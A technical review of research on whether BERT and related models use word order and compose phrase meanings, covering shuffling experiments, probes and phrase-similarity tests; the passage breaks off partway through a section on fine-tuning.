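A test set of pairs like the two sentences about the plot would require word order, since a classifier that ignored it would score exactly 50%. If a model predicts the same label after the words are reordered, it may be unable to use word order, or the task may not require it. Benchmark experiments often can't distinguish these possibilities.

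BERT's input includes position vectors, so reordering the words nearly always changes its vectors somewhat. But Hessel and Schofield (2021) found in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?* that its token vectors and attention weights change surprisingly little when the input is shuffled. Shuffling lowered performance by only about 4% on QNLI, where the model judges whether a text contains the answer to a question.

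### Shuffling the input of fine-tuned models

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (another variant of BERT) on six tasks with two labels each. For each model, they kept only examples it had classified correctly, with equal numbers for each label. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. Because the labels were balanced, a model that guessed would score 50%. The table gives the share of predictions that stayed correct, averaged over the three models and, for the shuffles, over ten random orders.

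| Task | Words shuffled (%) | Three-word chunks shuffled (%) | Two nouns swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 50.7 | 56.4 | 71.8 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from a text?) | 75.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 83.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 83.9 | 89.4 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 84.0 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
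| QNLI | 89.4 | 95.3 | 94.3 |

On CoLA, the models correctly labelled nearly all the shuffled sentences ungrammatical, and half of the sentences already had that label before shuffling. Fine-tuned BERT models can evidently detect wrong word order when trained to look for it.

On SST-2, the models kept 84% of their correct labels after shuffling, and their average confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. A classifier that ignored order would have kept every label, so order affected about one prediction in six. Swapping nouns usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, so the high score for swapped nouns isn't a sign of failure. For example, "The director wastes the cast" and "The cast wastes the director" are both negative.

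Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) obtained similar results in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*. They reshuffled each sentence until no two words that had been neighbours were still adjacent. On SST-2, a fine-tuned RoBERTa gave 84.8% of the shuffled sentences the same label as the originals. The figure was 83.3% when the words were sorted alphabetically and 82.5% when they were reversed.

Gupta and colleagues regard this as a serious fault. Crowd workers judged about 94% of a sample of shuffled sentences to be incomprehensible, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable model should choose its label at random for such input and report low confidence. This standard seems too strict for sentiment. In one of Pham and colleagues' examples, RoBERTa labelled "the film's performances are thrilling" positive in three different shuffled orders. Most people would probably make the same guess from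 the word "thrilling", and a model with only two labels can't reject the input. The model's confidence, which was 1.00 each time, is harder to defend.

Pham and colleagues also used LIME to measure how much each word contributed to RoBERTa's prediction before and after shuffling. They chose sentences that RoBERTa had classified correctly in five random orders. On SST-2 and three other tasks, the importance of individual words hardly changed, so "thrilling" counted about as much in a shuffled sentence as in the original. On CoLA and RTE, words became clearly less important once shuffling had removed their context.

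For QNLI, Pham and colleagues traced the insensitivity to word order back to attention. In RoBERTa, 15 of the 144 heads match similar words in the question and the answer, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of position. Disabling those heads lowered accuracy on correctly classified examples from 100% to 75.5%, while disabling 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. This is better evidence that particular heads matter than the earlier experiments that removed one head at a time, because it tests the effect of removing all the heads with the same apparent function together.

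### Shuffling pairs of sentences

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) studied MNLI, where a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They made 100 shuffled versions of each pair, with no word in its original position.

For pairs that RoBERTa-large had originally classified correctly, it gave the correct label to an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions, about twice what guessing would give. It also labelled at least one shuffled version correctly for 98.7% of the pairs, although its ordinary accuracy was 90.6%. This second figure is less informative, because a model guessing among the three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts.

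A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, would score 100% on the same measure. DistilBERT scored 77.5%, and three older non-Transformer networks scored between 77.3% and 84.2%. RoBERTa was therefore more sensitive to word order than the older models, though much less than one might expect.

Sinha and colleagues also gave two experts 200 shuffled pairs, of which they labelled 58% and 38% correctly. The researchers had selected only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in accuracy, but it does show that RoBERTa can use cues that people find hard to use.

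Some of those cues may come from grammar. The Transformers were more likely to label a shuffled sentence pair correctly when the parts of speech around each word resembled those that usually surround it in the training data. The older networks didn't show this pattern. But even when shuffling kept hardly any of the originally adjacent words together, the Transformers chose the correct label about 66% of the time.

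### Teaching models to notice shuffled text

A little extra training removes much of BERT's insensitivity to word order, so the insensitivity isn't built into its design. Gupta and colleagues gave RoBERTa a third label, "invalid", and trained it on both altered and ordinary sentences. On SST-2 it then recognised 96.4% of the invalid inputs, which included sentences with shuffled, missing or replaced words. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 94.0% to 92.8%. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reports that the same approach makes a BERT model for sentence pairs highly sensitive to order, even on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

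However, a model could learn to recognise shuffled text without using word order to work out meaning. For example, it could reject every shuffled review and still confuse "The plot was bad, not good" with "The plot was good, not bad", because both are valid sentences.

Using a less direct method, Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped, then fine-tuned it as usual. On shuffled SST-2 sentences, the share of labels that stayed correct fell from 84.3% to 77.0%, so the model had become more sensitive to word order. It was no better at judging reviews, with an average accuracy of 94.2% compared with 94.5% for the ordinary model, but it improved slightly on the four other tasks.

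### Pre-training on shuffled sentences

All the models so far had learned from billions of words in their normal order before their input was shuffled. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) instead trained RoBERTa-base from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words shuffled within each sentence. In other versions, they kept some chunks of two, three or four words intact. They then fine-tuned every model on ordinary text.

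The table includes three comparison models. One learned from words drawn at random according to their frequency, so it had no information about which words occur together. Another learned from ordinary text but had no position vectors. The third had no pre-training.

| Pre-training | SST-2 (%) | QNLI (%) | Parsing probe (UAS) | Verb agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 93.8 | 92.5 | 66.5 | 91.2 |
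| Shuffled, some four-word chunks intact | 92.5 | 91.7 | 66.5 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled, some two-word chunks intact | 91.8 | 90.5 | 64.7 | 61.3 |
| Shuffled word by word | 90.4 | 89.1 | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| Random words | 83.2 | 66.9 | 57.3 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary text, no position vectors | 83.2 | 77.6 | – | – |
| None | 82.0 | 62.2 | – | – |

Pre-training on ordinary text improved accuracy on SST-2 by 11.8 points over no pre-training, and pre-training on fully shuffled text improved it by 8.4. Most of pre-training's benefit for judging film reviews can therefore come from learning which words occur in the same sentence. Even on word-swapped paraphrases, a task designed to require word order, the model pre-trained on fully shuffled text scored within five points of the ordinary one.

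The last column shows that the shuffled models are weak at subject-verb agreement. The test hides a verb and checks whether the model gives a higher probability to the correct form, singular or plural. Many of the sentences have another noun between the subject and the verb. The fully shuffled model scored only 59%, where guessing would score 50%. It had seen the same words as the ordinary model but had no chance to learn English word order.

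The parsing probe, a linear model trained on newspaper sentences, scored the same for the ordinary model as for the one trained on four-word chunks, although their verb-agreement scores differed by 24 points. It also scored 57 with a model pre-trained on random words, which means much of its score must come from the probe's own training. Hewitt and Liang had tried to measure this problem with their control tasks.

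Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the good benchmark scores. Either the tasks don't require word order, or the models learn what they need to know about it during fine-tuning. To compare these explanations, they also shuffled the fine-tuning data and tested the models on ordinary sentences. Accuracy fell only slightly on QNLI and QQP but noticeably on the other tasks, including SST-2, where models could still exceed 80%. Both explanations therefore seem partly right.

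### How order information survived the shuffling

In the table, the model pre-trained on fully shuffled text scored 90.4% on SST-2, but the one pre-trained on ordinary text without position vectors scored only 83.2%. This is puzzling because position vectors should have been useless to the first model if shuffling had destroyed all information about order.

Ravishankar and colleagues found that the shuffling had left some information about order in the text, because Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them into pieces. The pieces of a word like "flightless" stayed together in the right order, so the model could learn that neighbouring positions are related. In the model trained on shuffled text, many heads attend mostly to adjacent tokens even in the first layer, whereas heads in the model without position vectors have no such clear preference.

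Shuffling the pieces themselves removed most of this signal, but not all. Some words, such as "thank", are more common in short sentences, so a model can partly infer where a sentence ends from the words in it. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this with small models trained on random words. The position vectors showed a pattern only when short and long sentences had different word frequencies.

They also repeated their test of which word comes first on the fully shuffled model, which scored 66.0% with 2,000 training examples and 71.8% with 10,000, compared with about 80% for the ordinary model. A second probe, which predicted a word's position in the sentence, explained 60% of the variation in position for the shuffled model, 68% for the ordinary model and 3% for the model without position vectors.

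Ravishankar and colleagues conclude that shuffled models contain substantial information about natural word order, but the probes show only that the models preserve information about position. The test sentences were in their natural order, so the position vectors supplied the answer, and the residual connections could carry it to the last layer. The models' poor verb agreement suggests that they had learned little about which orders are normal in English.

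In another experiment, Ravishankar and colleagues took the model pre-trained without position vectors and gave it new, trainable ones just before fine-tuning. This helped on MNLI, where random noise had a similar effect, but not on SST-2 or the three other tasks. A shuffled model can apparently learn to use word order during fine-tuning only because pre-training has already taught it to use position vectors.

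### When only order shows who did what

Ordinary sentences are a weak test of whether a model uses word order, because their words often reveal the meaning. Given "chopped", "chef" and "onion", a reader would guess that the chef did the chopping. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) therefore studied sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", where that guess is wrong. They trained probes to classify a word as subject or object from its vector.

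In BERT's early layers, the vectors mostly reflected a word's usual grammatical role, so "onion" looked like an object. In later layers, word order was crucial, and the vectors reflected the word's actual role in the sentence. BERT therefore combines each word's position with information about the other words to represent who did what to whom.

This explains how BERT can encode word order and still seem insensitive to it on most text. When words have their usual roles in a sentence, a model that relies on order gives the same answer as one that relies on word meanings. However, the finding only shows that the vectors encode order, and a sentiment classifier built on BERT might not use that information.

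### Syntax trees from a shuffled model

Vigneaux and colleagues applied the structural probe to the RoBERTa that Sinha and colleagues had pre-trained on fully shuffled text. The probe recovered at most 9.3% of the links between words, compared with 81.5% for BERT-base. The distance between two words, which strongly affects recovery in BERT, made almost no difference. Fixed expressions such as "as well as", among the best-recovered relations in BERT, were among the worst in this model. Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that the patterns they found in BERT depend on pre-training with natural word order.

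The score is so low that it needs its own explanation. In a random tree over 20 words, any given link has a 2/20 chance of appearing, so guessing would recover about 10% of the links. The probe did no better at any layer. Hewitt and Manning's probe did much better even on word vectors without context, and so did simply linking each word to the next. A probe should also beat chance on a model that preserves word positions as well as Ravishankar and colleagues found.

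The result also conflicts with the parsing probe's score of 57 for the same type of model on newspaper sentences, especially since UAS is the stricter measure. The parsing probe is more flexible and may learn more from its own training data, which could explain part of the gap. A technical problem, such as a mismatch between the model's tokens and the treebank's words, could also produce a score near chance at every layer. Until someone repeats the test, the result is weak evidence about how much syntax a shuffled model encodes.

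### What the benchmarks require

Classifying SST-2 reviews evidently requires little information about word order. A RoBERTa without position vectors can't use word order, yet it scores 83.2%, about the same as Socher and colleagues' Naive Bayes classifier. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary RoBERTa only on shuffled reviews, it scored 92.0% on normal ones, two points below a model fine-tuned on normal text. Sinha and colleagues reported a noticeable drop, which might suggest a larger loss, but in both experiments the model learned most of what it needed from shuffled reviews.

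Single words explain much of RoBERTa's ability to classify shuffled reviews. Pham and colleagues took the reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly in all five random orders and looked up each review's most important word in a dictionary of positive and negative terms. When the word was positive, the review was always positive, and when it was negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time. These figures cover only the roughly 57% of words that were in the dictionary, and reviews classified correctly after shuffling are the most likely to depend on a single word. For the whole development set, they estimate that one word is enough to predict at least 60% of the labels, modestly better than guessing.

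A sentence's words also limit the orders in which it makes sense. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) found that shuffling lowers performance on most of the tasks in GLUE, the benchmark that includes SST-2. But performance drops little or not at all if a language model first puts the words back into a likely order. For most sentences in these tasks, the order therefore adds little that can't be inferred from the words. The two sentences about the plot are an exception, because both orders are likely.

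In *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, Wu, Liu and Potts (2022) kept the word order but replaced each word in a dataset with another of similar frequency, so "the worst titles in recent cinematic history" became "a engaging semi is everyone dull dark". When BERT was fine-tuned and tested on such text, its F1 score on a three-class version of SST fell only from 0.71 to 0.65. A bag-of-words model trained on normal English scored 0.59. This is another reason not to treat a high benchmark score as proof that a model understands English sentences, though the experiment doesn't measure sensitivity to word order.

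Ravishankar and colleagues also tested the shuffled models on harder benchmarks, including WinoGrande, which has problems such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." To work out that "he" is Sid, a reader has to know who explained the theory to whom, and in English that depends on word order. WinoGrande also excludes examples that a model could solve from word associations alone.

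| Pre-training | WinoGrande (%) | Yes/no questions, BoolQ (%) | Choosing a cause or effect, COPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 62.9 | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Shuffled, some four-word chunks intact | 59.5 | 73.5 | 60.8 |
| Shuffled word by word | 55.7 | 72.4 | 59.7 |
| Ordinary text, no position vectors | 52.7 | 66.0 | 55.6 |

Chance accuracy on WinoGrande is 50%, so pre-training on shuffled text removed more than half of the ordinary model's advantage over chance. On SST-2, it removed only about 3 of the ordinary model's 44 points above chance. The fully shuffled model also did nearly as well as the ordinary one on COPA.

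Results on word analogies don't fit this division between tasks. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested the same models on analogies and found that pre-training on shuffled text sometimes lowered the score slightly and sometimes raised it. The paper lists three possible reasons why shuffling does so little harm: the tasks may not require word order, the models may not rely on it, or the shuffled text may keep the essential information. It notes that researchers have yet to test these explanations widely.

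## Whether phrase vectors combine the meanings of their words

BERT's vectors contain information about word order, and a probe can recover much of a sentence's syntax tree from them, but this doesn't show that BERT combines the words of a phrase into a single meaning. In the most direct tests, researchers compared phrase vectors from BERT and four similar models with people's judgments of which phrases have similar meanings. The vectors matched the judgments well, but mostly because phrases with similar meanings tend to share words. When the researchers held the amount of shared wording constant, most of the match disappeared, and fine-tuning restored only a little of it.

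### What compositionality requires

The principle of compositionality, that a phrase's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and on how syntax combines them, is too vague to test directly, as Liu and Neubig (2022) point out in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* One version they consider testable is that a phrase's vector v(ab) can be calculated from the vectors of its two parts:

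v(ab) = f(v(a), v(b))

The phrases "law school" and "school law" show what f has to do. A law school is a school that teaches law, while school law is law about schools. A model's vectors could reflect this difference to three degrees:

- They are sensitive to word order if the two phrases get different vectors.
- They encode the tree if a probe can tell from them that "school" governs "law" in the first phrase and "law" governs "school" in the second.
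- They represent the combined meaning if phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors, whichever words the phrases contain.

Sensitivity to word order isn't enough for f to capture meaning. Let "law" be (1, 0) and "school" be (0, 1). If f adds the vectors, "law school" and "school law" both get (1, 1). If f multiplies the first word by 0.4 and the second by 0.6 before adding the vectors, "law school" gets (0.4, 0.6) and "school law" gets (0.6, 0.4). But the same rule would also separate "adult female" from "female adult", which mean nearly the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the similarity of that pair at 0.812, compared with 0.382 for "law school" and "school law". A good f has to keep "adult female" and "female adult" close together while separating "law school" from "school law".

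### Tensor products over tree positions

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, tried to imitate BERT-base's [CLS] vectors with a simpler model whose method of combining words is known. It represents a sentence as a sum of tensor products:

v ≈ M Σᵢ (fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ)

Here fᵢ is a vector for word i, rᵢ is a vector for the word's role in the sentence, and M is a learned matrix. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in fᵢ by every number in rᵢ. For example, suppose "law" is (1, 2) and "school" is (3, 1), with roles (1, 0) for the first word and (0, 1) for the second.

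| Roles | law school | school law |
|---|---|---|
| First and second position | (1, 3, 2, 1) | (3, 1, 1, 2) |
| The role (1, 0) for every word | (4, 0, 3, 0) | (4, 0, 3, 0) |

The researcher chooses what counts as a role. As roles, Jawahar and colleagues tried a word's position from the left, its position from the right, both together, and its place in the syntax tree (for example, "right child of the left child"). As controls, they used places in random trees and a single role for all words. They took the word vectors from BERT's input layer and trained the rest of the model to reproduce the [CLS] vector. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, on sentences from SNLI.

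| Roles | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax tree | 0.5 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 15.5 | 27.8 |
| Random tree | 0.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 21.4 | 34.0 |
| Position from the left | 0.5 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 17.9 | 30.5 |
| Position from the right | 0.4 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 20.3 | 33.9 |
| Both positions | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 20.1 | 33.4 |
| One role for all words | 0.6 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 22.1 | 34.8 |

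The syntax tree gives the lowest error in every layer from layer 5 upwards. Random trees do little better than a single role, so the improvement comes from the correct tree and not just from having more roles. Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT implicitly uses a tree-based scheme.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. In layer 12, ignoring word order raises the error by only 25%. The errors also have no natural scale, so unless we know how much BERT's vectors vary between sentences, we can't tell whether an error of 27.8 is a close match or a poor one.

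Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the vectors represent combined meanings. A sum of tensor products is essentially a list of words labelled with their positions. It combines "hot" and "dog" in the same way as "hot" and "soup", although a hot dog is not a dog. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that BERT encodes syntax, which the structural probe also supports, than that BERT composes meaning.

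In the same paper, Jawahar and colleagues tested whether a classifier could detect that two neighbouring words had been swapped, using only the [CLS] vector. Its accuracy was 50.3% with layer 1 and 87.0% with layer 9. With layer 9 of an untrained BERT, accuracy was about 37 points lower. Detecting a swap is easier than working out what the new word order means. They also grouped vectors for short phrases and found that the groups matched grammatical types, such as noun phrase and verb phrase, best in the lowest layers.

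### Phrases with and without shared words

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, tested meaning more directly. They used BiRD, which contains 3,345 pairs of phrases with human ratings of similarity. People rated "average person" and "ordinary citizen" 0.724, for example, and "average person" and "country" 0.255. Yu and Ettinger measured how well these ratings correlated with the cosine similarity of each pair's vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

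They tested the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. Since these models have no single vector for a phrase, the researchers tried five candidates in every layer: the [CLS] vector, the [SEP] vector, the vector of the phrase's last word, the average over the phrase's tokens, and the average over all tokens.

The averages matched human ratings well on the full collection. But a model can do well here by detecting shared words, since phrases that share a word often have related meanings. Yu and Ettinger therefore repeated the test on the 410 pairs whose phrases contain the same two words in opposite order, like "law school" and "school law". Correlations fell sharply for all five models, often to about zero. Placing the phrases in full sentences helped a little, but the highest correlation was still below 0.3.

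The second test was paraphrase classification, in which a small network used the vectors of two phrases to classify them as paraphrases or not. In the first version, the non-paraphrases were random phrases, and accuracy was very high. In the controlled version, the two phrases always shared exactly half of their words. For example, "communication infrastructure" was paired with its paraphrase "telecommunications infrastructure" and with "data infrastructure", which is not a paraphrase. Accuracy fell to slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and reached at most about 60% when the phrases appeared in sentences.

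This second result is harder to interpret than the first. A reader could reject "data infrastructure" by comparing "data" with "communication", without combining either word with "infrastructure". So good information about individual words should have helped the classifier even if the phrase vectors didn't combine word meanings. Its near-chance score suggests the task was also hard for other reasons, such as doubtful labels or too few training examples.

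The models did much better on an older test of word senses, in which the vector for "horse ran" should be closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and the vector for "color ran" should be closer to "dissolve". All five models did well overall, but the test has only 16 combinations of phrase and comparison word. Yu and Ettinger also warn that the models might be relying on single words, since "horse" is related to "gallop" with or without "ran".

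### Fine-tuning on paraphrases and on sentiment

Pre-training may not require a model to combine word meanings. Yu and Ettinger's second study, *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (2021), fine-tuned the same five models on two tasks that seemed to require it, then repeated both tests.

The first task was PAWS-QQP, part of a paraphrase dataset that Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) introduced in *PAWS*. Its sentence pairs share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The training set has 11,988 pairs. The second task was five-class sentiment classification on both the labelled phrases and the sentences in SST.

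On the full BiRD collection, both kinds of fine-tuning brought small improvements for most models. On the 410 mirrored pairs, the results varied more:

- Fine-tuning on PAWS-QQP slightly lowered the correlations at many layers for most models. The exceptions were mainly XLM-RoBERTa and XLNet, often where the correlation had been negative before.
- Fine-tuning on SST raised BERT's highest correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.39. XLM-RoBERTa and XLNet also improved.
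- RoBERTa got worse after either kind of fine-tuning, whichever phrase vector the researchers used. It had improved more than any other model on the full collection, so it may have learned to preserve information about individual words at the expense of information about phrases.

Accuracy on the controlled paraphrase test stayed just above chance for every model. RoBERTa's best score rose by about three points after fine-tuning on SST and by about two after fine-tuning on PAWS-QQP.

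BERT's improvement on the mirrored pairs is probably real. Yu and Ettinger report the highest correlation from about 60 combinations of layer and phrase vector. With 410 pairs, the highest of that many could exceed 0.1 by luck alone, but luck can't explain a rise to 0.39. The effect is still modest, since cosine similarity accounts for about 15% of the variation in human ratings (the square of the correlation), up from 4%.

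The improvement is also concentrated in the [CLS] vector, where it peaks suddenly at layer 4. A classifier reads [CLS] from the last layer, so the gain at layer 4 may not reach its prediction in the same form. Yu and Ettinger found that [CLS] stays close to its pre-trained state until layer 5 and then changes quickly. They suggest that the peak reflects both information kept from pre-training and a new sensitivity to phrases.

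To find out which part of SST helped, they fine-tuned BERT separately on phrases of each length from two to six words. Each set had about 10,000 to 15,000 phrases. The peak at layer 4 appeared to some extent for every length. It was highest after training on two-word phrases, which match the length of the test phrases, and lowest after six-word phrases. Training on all of SST gave a higher peak than any single length.

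Yu and Ettinger think that training on phrases of mixed lengths makes BERT more sensitive to how phrases are built. But the full treebank also provided more than ten times as much training data. Training on a mixed-length set of about 12,000 phrases would separate the effect of mixed lengths from the effect of more data.

### A shortcut in the paraphrase data

PAWS-QQP didn't help, which is surprising because it seems to require exactly what the mirrored pairs test. Zhang and colleagues reported that models trained on earlier paraphrase data scored below 40% on PAWS, and that adding PAWS examples to their training raised their scores to 85%.

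Yu and Ettinger suspected that models could learn the labels without learning to combine meanings. Zhang and colleagues had created the pairs partly by swapping words and partly by translating sentences into another language and back. Yu and Ettinger measured how far the first swapped word had moved:

relative swap distance = |position in sentence 1 − position in sentence 2| / length of the longer sentence

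In the example about flights, "New" moves from third to fifth place in a sentence of six words, so the distance is 2/6, or about 0.33. Pairs tended to be paraphrases when this distance was short and non-paraphrases when it was long. A linear classifier given only the distance was right 71.34% of the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy on PAWS-QQP (%) |
|---|---|
| Swap distance only | 71.34 |
| BERT | 80.13 |
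| DistilBERT | 81.98 |
| XLNet | 88.24 |
| RoBERTa | 90.81 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 91.18 |

BERT and a classifier without access to the words differ by less than nine points. This would explain why BERT gained nothing on the mirrored pairs and why fine-tuning on PAWS-QQP left its vectors almost unchanged.

The 71.34% score needs a baseline, though. If 70% of the pairs weren't paraphrases, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 70%. The labels may well be that unequal, since the early models scored below 40%, as we would expect if they called nearly every pair a paraphrase and fewer than 40% were. In that case, using swap distance may be little better than always answering "no".

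Yu and Ettinger also show that the fine-tuned models tend to answer "no" when the swap distance is long. An accurate model would do this even if it ignored distance, because the correct labels follow the same pattern. RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, which are over 90% accurate, must also use other information. So the experiment shows that the models could have used swap distance as a shortcut, but not that they did. Testing them on pairs where swap distance doesn't predict the label would settle this.

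### Objections to the tests

Two vectors can differ in a few important numbers and still have a cosine similarity close to 1. The vectors of pre-trained models also tend to point in similar directions, so raw cosines are high whatever the phrases mean. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) predicted the vector of a request, such as one for an adventure film at a certain cinema, by adding up vectors for its concepts (genre, cinema, location). In an extreme case, an untrained BERT, the predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine of 0.9884, compared with 0.9882 when the concepts were randomly reassigned.

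Uniformly high cosines don't affect a correlation, which depends only on whether some pairs score higher than others. Yu and Ettinger also used the paraphrase classifier, partly because a trained network can find information that cosines miss. It found little, but the doubts about that test weaken this evidence. Their tests therefore don't rule out that BERT represents combined meanings in a small part of the vector, as it does with syntax trees.

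A study that also used cosines was more favourable to BERT. Buijtelaar and Pezzelle (2023), in *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds*, looked at 628 compounds that people had rated from 0 to 10 for which half contributes more to the meaning. "Handgun" scores 8.13, because a handgun is a kind of gun, and "wartime" scores 3.47. They estimated the rating from BERT's vectors as

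dominance = 5(R − L) + 5

where R is the cosine between the compound and its right half, and L the cosine between the compound and its left half. Given each compound without context, BERT-base's estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.39. When the researchers reversed the compounds, so that "wartime" became "timewar", the correlation with the original ratings fell to 0.11. Buijtelaar and Pezzelle conclude that BERT's vectors reflect the relation between the two halves.

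The drop shows that order affects how much each half contributes. But "timewar" is not a real word, and the tokenizer probably splits it into pieces, while it would keep a common compound whole. Unfamiliarity could therefore explain part of the difference. "Law school" and "school law" avoid this problem because both are ordinary English.

**Short phrases.** Two words are the smallest possible test, and BERT may do better with longer expressions that resemble its training text. Liu and Neubig used 823,000 phrases of two or more words and tried to predict each phrase's vector from the vectors of its two parts. A weighted sum plus a constant worked best in most cases. For BERT's [CLS] vector it was

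v(ab) ≈ 12 v(a) + 20 v(b) + β

where β is a constant vector. The right-hand part counts for more, so the formula gives different results for "law school" and "school law". BERT's phrase vectors are therefore fairly predictable from their parts.

However, predictability is desirable only when a phrase's meaning comes from the meanings of its words, as in "population growth" but not "gravy train". Liu and Neubig collected human ratings of how compositional 1,001 phrases are. The phrases included idioms and ordinary phrases with the same grammar and similar frequency. Liu and Neubig checked whether the more compositional phrases had more predictable vectors. For BERT, the correlation was −0.02 with [CLS] and 0.13 with the average over all tokens, so BERT seems to combine idioms and literal phrases in much the same way. RoBERTa had the highest correlation of any model, at 0.19.

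People disagree about how similar "law school" and "school law" are, and this limits the correlation any model can reach. If two independent sets of ratings correlate at ρ, a model that matched the true average exactly would be expected to reach only √ρ, or 0.8 when ρ is 0.64. The limit may be lower for the mirrored pairs than for the full collection if their ratings vary less from one pair to the next. Yu and Ettinger don't report how reliable the ratings are, so noise in them could explain some of the drop. It can't explain all of it, because BERT reached 0.39 on the same pairs after fine-tuning.

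There is also a problem in the other direction, since the mirrored pairs don't remove every clue from single words. Suppose a model only computes the weighted average from the earlier example, with 0.4 for the first word and 0.6 for the second. If the two word vectors have length 1 and cosine c, the mirrored phrases have a cosine of

(0.48 + 0.52c) / (0.52 + 0.48c)

This is 0.92 when the words are unrelated (c = 0) and 0.97 when c is 0.5. If people also give higher ratings to mirrored pairs whose words are related, this model would produce a positive correlation without representing combined meanings. A correlation near zero is therefore fairly clear evidence against composition, but a correlation of 0.39 is weaker evidence for it.

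### Newer models and newer tests

Embedding models, which represent whole texts as single vectors, do better than BERT on some of these measures. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) predicted the vectors of 8,956 compounds, such as "bookstore", from the vectors of their two halves. They compared the cosines between each compound's predicted and actual vectors with the cosines between random pairs of compounds. The last column shows how far apart these two sets of cosines are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate).

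| Model | Method | Mean cosine | Separation from random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Addition | 0.891 | 0.289 |
| BERT | Linear regression | 0.932 | 0.501 |
| Google | Addition | 0.852 | 0.824 |
| Mistral | Addition | 0.854 | 0.829 |
| OpenAI | Addition | 0.609 | 0.819 |

BERT has the highest cosines but the poorest separation, so its high cosines are weak evidence that it combines word meanings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BERT, because Nagar and colleagues used its [CLS] vector without fine-tuning, and pre-training uses that vector only to predict whether one passage follows another. Addition also ignores word order, so its success shows that a compound's vector resembles the vectors of both its words, but not that the newer models can tell "law school" from "school law".

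Shared words still strongly influence newer models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared nine models, from BERT-base to one with 70 billion parameters, and found that sharing a word form makes internal activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence, a paraphrase with different wording, and a sentence with similar wording but a different meaning. A model succeeded if it placed the first two closest together. Two recent embedding models were almost perfect when the third sentence changed a name, but did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

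None of these tests measures whether a model represents the relation between the two nouns, which is the main difference between "law school" and "school law". Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux (2024), in *How Is a “Kitchen Chair” like a “Farm Horse”?*, designed probes for such relations. The two phrases in the title share no words, but in each the first noun names the place where the second belongs. Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models*, found that the relation can be recovered from decoders' vectors.

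A model may encode such information without using it reliably. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested decoders with 2 to 14 billion parameters on inferences such as "a red car is a red vehicle", which is valid, and "a small elephant is a small animal", which isn't. Linear probes on the models' vectors predicted the right answers better than chance. The models' own answers were poor, with F1 scores between 0.33 and 0.43, and neither larger size nor instruction tuning improved them consistently. These decoders are far weaker than the best models of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The probes also learned from labelled examples, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Dhar and colleagues recommend changing the vectors directly to test whether the models' answers depend on the information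 the probes recovered.

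## What fine-tuning changes inside BERT

Much of the evidence about BERT's attention and syntax comes from the pre-trained model, but a sentiment classifier is a fine-tuned copy in which all the parameters have changed. Studies that compare the two mostly find that the top layers change most and that probes can still recover most of the grammatical information. However, training on film reviews makes word order harder to recover from the upper layers.

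### Attention patterns after fine-tuning

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT-base separately on seven GLUE tasks, including SST-2. They sorted plots of the attention weights into five patterns:

- vertical, where most tokens attend to [CLS] or [SEP];
- diagonal, where tokens attend to the previous or next token;
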